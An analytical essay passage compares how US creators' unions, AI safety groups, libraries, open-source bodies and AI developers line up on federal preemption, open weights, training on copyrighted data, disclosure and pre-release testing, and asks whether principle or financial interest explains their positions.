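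Since 2025 the two groups have had a more practical reason to cooperate. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed preemption, a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI. It could override state protections for actors' voices as well as state rules on frontier models. In May 2025 the Human Artistry Campaign sent Senate leaders *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), a letter on behalf of more than 180 creative organisations. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, sent a similar letter with Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which both campaign for AI safety, and it named creators among the people who would lose protection.

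The coalition grew when supporters of preemption tried to add it to a defence spending bill. The campaign group Demand Progress collected more than 250 signatories against it, including SAG-AFTRA and Mozilla, which has supported every major letter in defence of open weights. In June 2026 Demand Progress organised another letter, with more than 130 groups, against the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Radio Free, *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*, 2026). EFF spent part of 2025 fighting state AI bills because it thought rights holders were using them to control fair uses, but that doesn't mean it wanted Congress to ban state AI laws altogether.

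These letters defend the right of states to legislate, so people can sign them without agreeing on what the laws should say. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), from a January 2026 meeting in New Orleans, goes much further. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. It also calls for independent review of highly autonomous systems and pre-release tests of whether chatbots worsen users' mental health.

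The declaration does not mention copyright or open weights. The closest it comes is a clause that would let people delete their personal data from training sets and from anything a system has inferred from it. An actor could probably use that clause for recordings of his voice, but a novelist could hardly call her published novel personal data. A developer that releases open weights would find it difficult to honour deletion requests once people had downloaded its model.

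SAG-AFTRA signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* alongside Encode and the safety campaign ControlAI. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Ed Newton-Rex, whose organisation Fairly Trained certifies models trained on data their developers had permission to use, also signed. The individual signatories include some founders of the open movement: Lawrence Lessig of Creative Commons, Peter Suber of the Budapest Open Access Initiative, and Rufus Pollock, who founded the Open Knowledge Foundation. Connor Leahy, a co-founder of EleutherAI, signed for ControlAI. Creative Commons, EFF and the library associations are not among the organisations that signed, so the founders' signatures do not commit the open movement. They do show that a person can want both free access to knowledge and a halt to superintelligence.

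Gordon-Levitt also helped start the Creators Coalition on AI, which stays closer to the film industry's concerns. The Decoder's *Oscar winners and Hollywood A-listers launch coalition to set AI rules* lists the coalition's aims as consent and fair pay for training data, job protection, safeguards against deepfakes and misuse, and keeping human creativity at the centre.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft bill combined demands from creators and safety groups. *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, April 2026) listed the Authors Guild, RIAA, the Motion Picture Association and the News/Media Alliance as supporters, along with Encode, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network. RIAA welcomed the limits on unlicensed training. The AI Policy Network praised the collection of data on loss of control, and Encode praised the attention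 to national security. None of the safety groups mentioned copyright in their statements.

This looks like ordinary political bargaining, and it is weak evidence that safety groups consider training on books theft. But the groups are supporting the whole draft, including a clause that could make it illegal for EleutherAI or the Allen Institute to train on ordinary web pages without permission. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) objects to that clause and many others, arguing that they would destroy America's technological lead.

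### Ten positions compared

SB 1047 is listed under "testing" because it would have required developers to assess, before release, whether their largest models could cause catastrophic harm. An organization may well have a view on a question marked "not checked".

| Body | Open weights | Training without permission | Disclosure of training data | Mandatory testing before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
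| American Library Association and ARL | The former's 2026 guidance favours open-source tools | Fair use, in the Library Copyright Alliance's 2025 statement | Klosek and McColgan call the CLEAR Act unworkable | Not checked |
| EFF | Signed the March 2024 letter in their favour | EFF defends it as fair use | Not checked | Its June 2026 protest accepts that limited rules may become justified |
| Open Source Initiative | Its July 2026 statement opposes restrictions | Joined Re:Create, by the Open Source Initiative's own account | Its 2024 definition requires a description of all the data | No view on whether to regulate AI, according to Steen-James |
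| Chamber of Progress | Not checked | Chamber of Progress opposes a licensing regime | Not checked | Opposed SB 1047, as the Los Angeles Times reports |
| Meta | Signed the 2026 industry letter in their favour | Claimed fair use in *Kadrey* | Not checked | Opposed SB 1047, as the Los Angeles Times reports |
| Anthropic | Amodei's July 2026 post opposes a general ban | Claimed fair use in *Bartz* | Not checked | Amodei's post supports it for the most capable models |
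| SAG-AFTRA | Not checked | Wants consent, in the statement quoted by Fox News | Endorsed the CLEAR Act, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff | Supported SB 1047, according to the National Organization for Women |
| Authors Guild | Not checked | Supports Blackburn's ban, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn | Endorsed the CLEAR Act, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff | No position in its statement to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn |
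| Encode | Not checked | No position in its statement to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn | No position in the same statement | Signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which demands it for chatbots |
| Future of Life Institute | Not checked | No position in the Future of Life Institute's declaration | No position in the declaration | The declaration demands it for chatbots |

Anthropic agrees with Meta and the library associations about training on books, but is closer to the actors' union on testing. Meta and the Open Source Initiative both defend open weights, though they disagree about what counts as open source.

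### Principle or interest?

Financial interest explains the companies' positions on copyright well, since developers want cheap training data and publishers want to sell it. The settlement in *Bartz* showed authors how much a copyright claim could be worth. Currier quotes a press report that Chamber of Progress's past or current funders include Meta, Google and Midjourney, all of which were facing copyright suits, as well as Nvidia and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. These funders would benefit directly if President Trump granted the group's October 2025 request to have the government oppose large class actions and heavy damages in AI copyright cases, which was reported in Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Group Urges Trump to Intervene in AI Copyright Suits* (2025).

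Self-interest explains the libraries' position less well. They earn nothing when Meta wins a fair use case, and they were defending the mass scanning of books a decade before ChatGPT. They do have practical interests, because a defeat for AI developers might limit libraries' own research and the CLEAR Act could create a great deal of work for them. ARL has also relied on industry material. When it briefed congressional staff on fair use, it recommended two CCIA publications, one of them about transparency in training data. Shared membership of Re:Create gives the industry a way to influence libraries, but it is not evidence that the industry pays for their views.

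The Open Source Initiative depends on sponsors, who provided $357,000 of its $667,000 revenue in 2025, or 54%. It blames part of that year's fall in revenue on weaker technology sponsorship. It spent almost $378,000 on policy and standards work, and drew on its reserves to cover a deficit of $462,000. Sponsors that provide this much of its revenue could influence it, but in the same year it lobbied European legislators against openwashing, a campaign that large technology companies had little reason to welcome.

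The actors probably supported SB 1047 more out of conviction than for money, since the bill would not have paid them anything. They had other reasons to distrust AI companies, having gone on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Elon Musk also supported the bill. His company xAI competed with OpenAI, but the bill would have applied to xAI too.

The alliance between libraries and large developers may not survive a clear ruling against fair use. A company that could afford licences might eventually favour a rule that kept out poorer competitors, but a library that wanted to train a model on its own newspaper collection would still need fair use.
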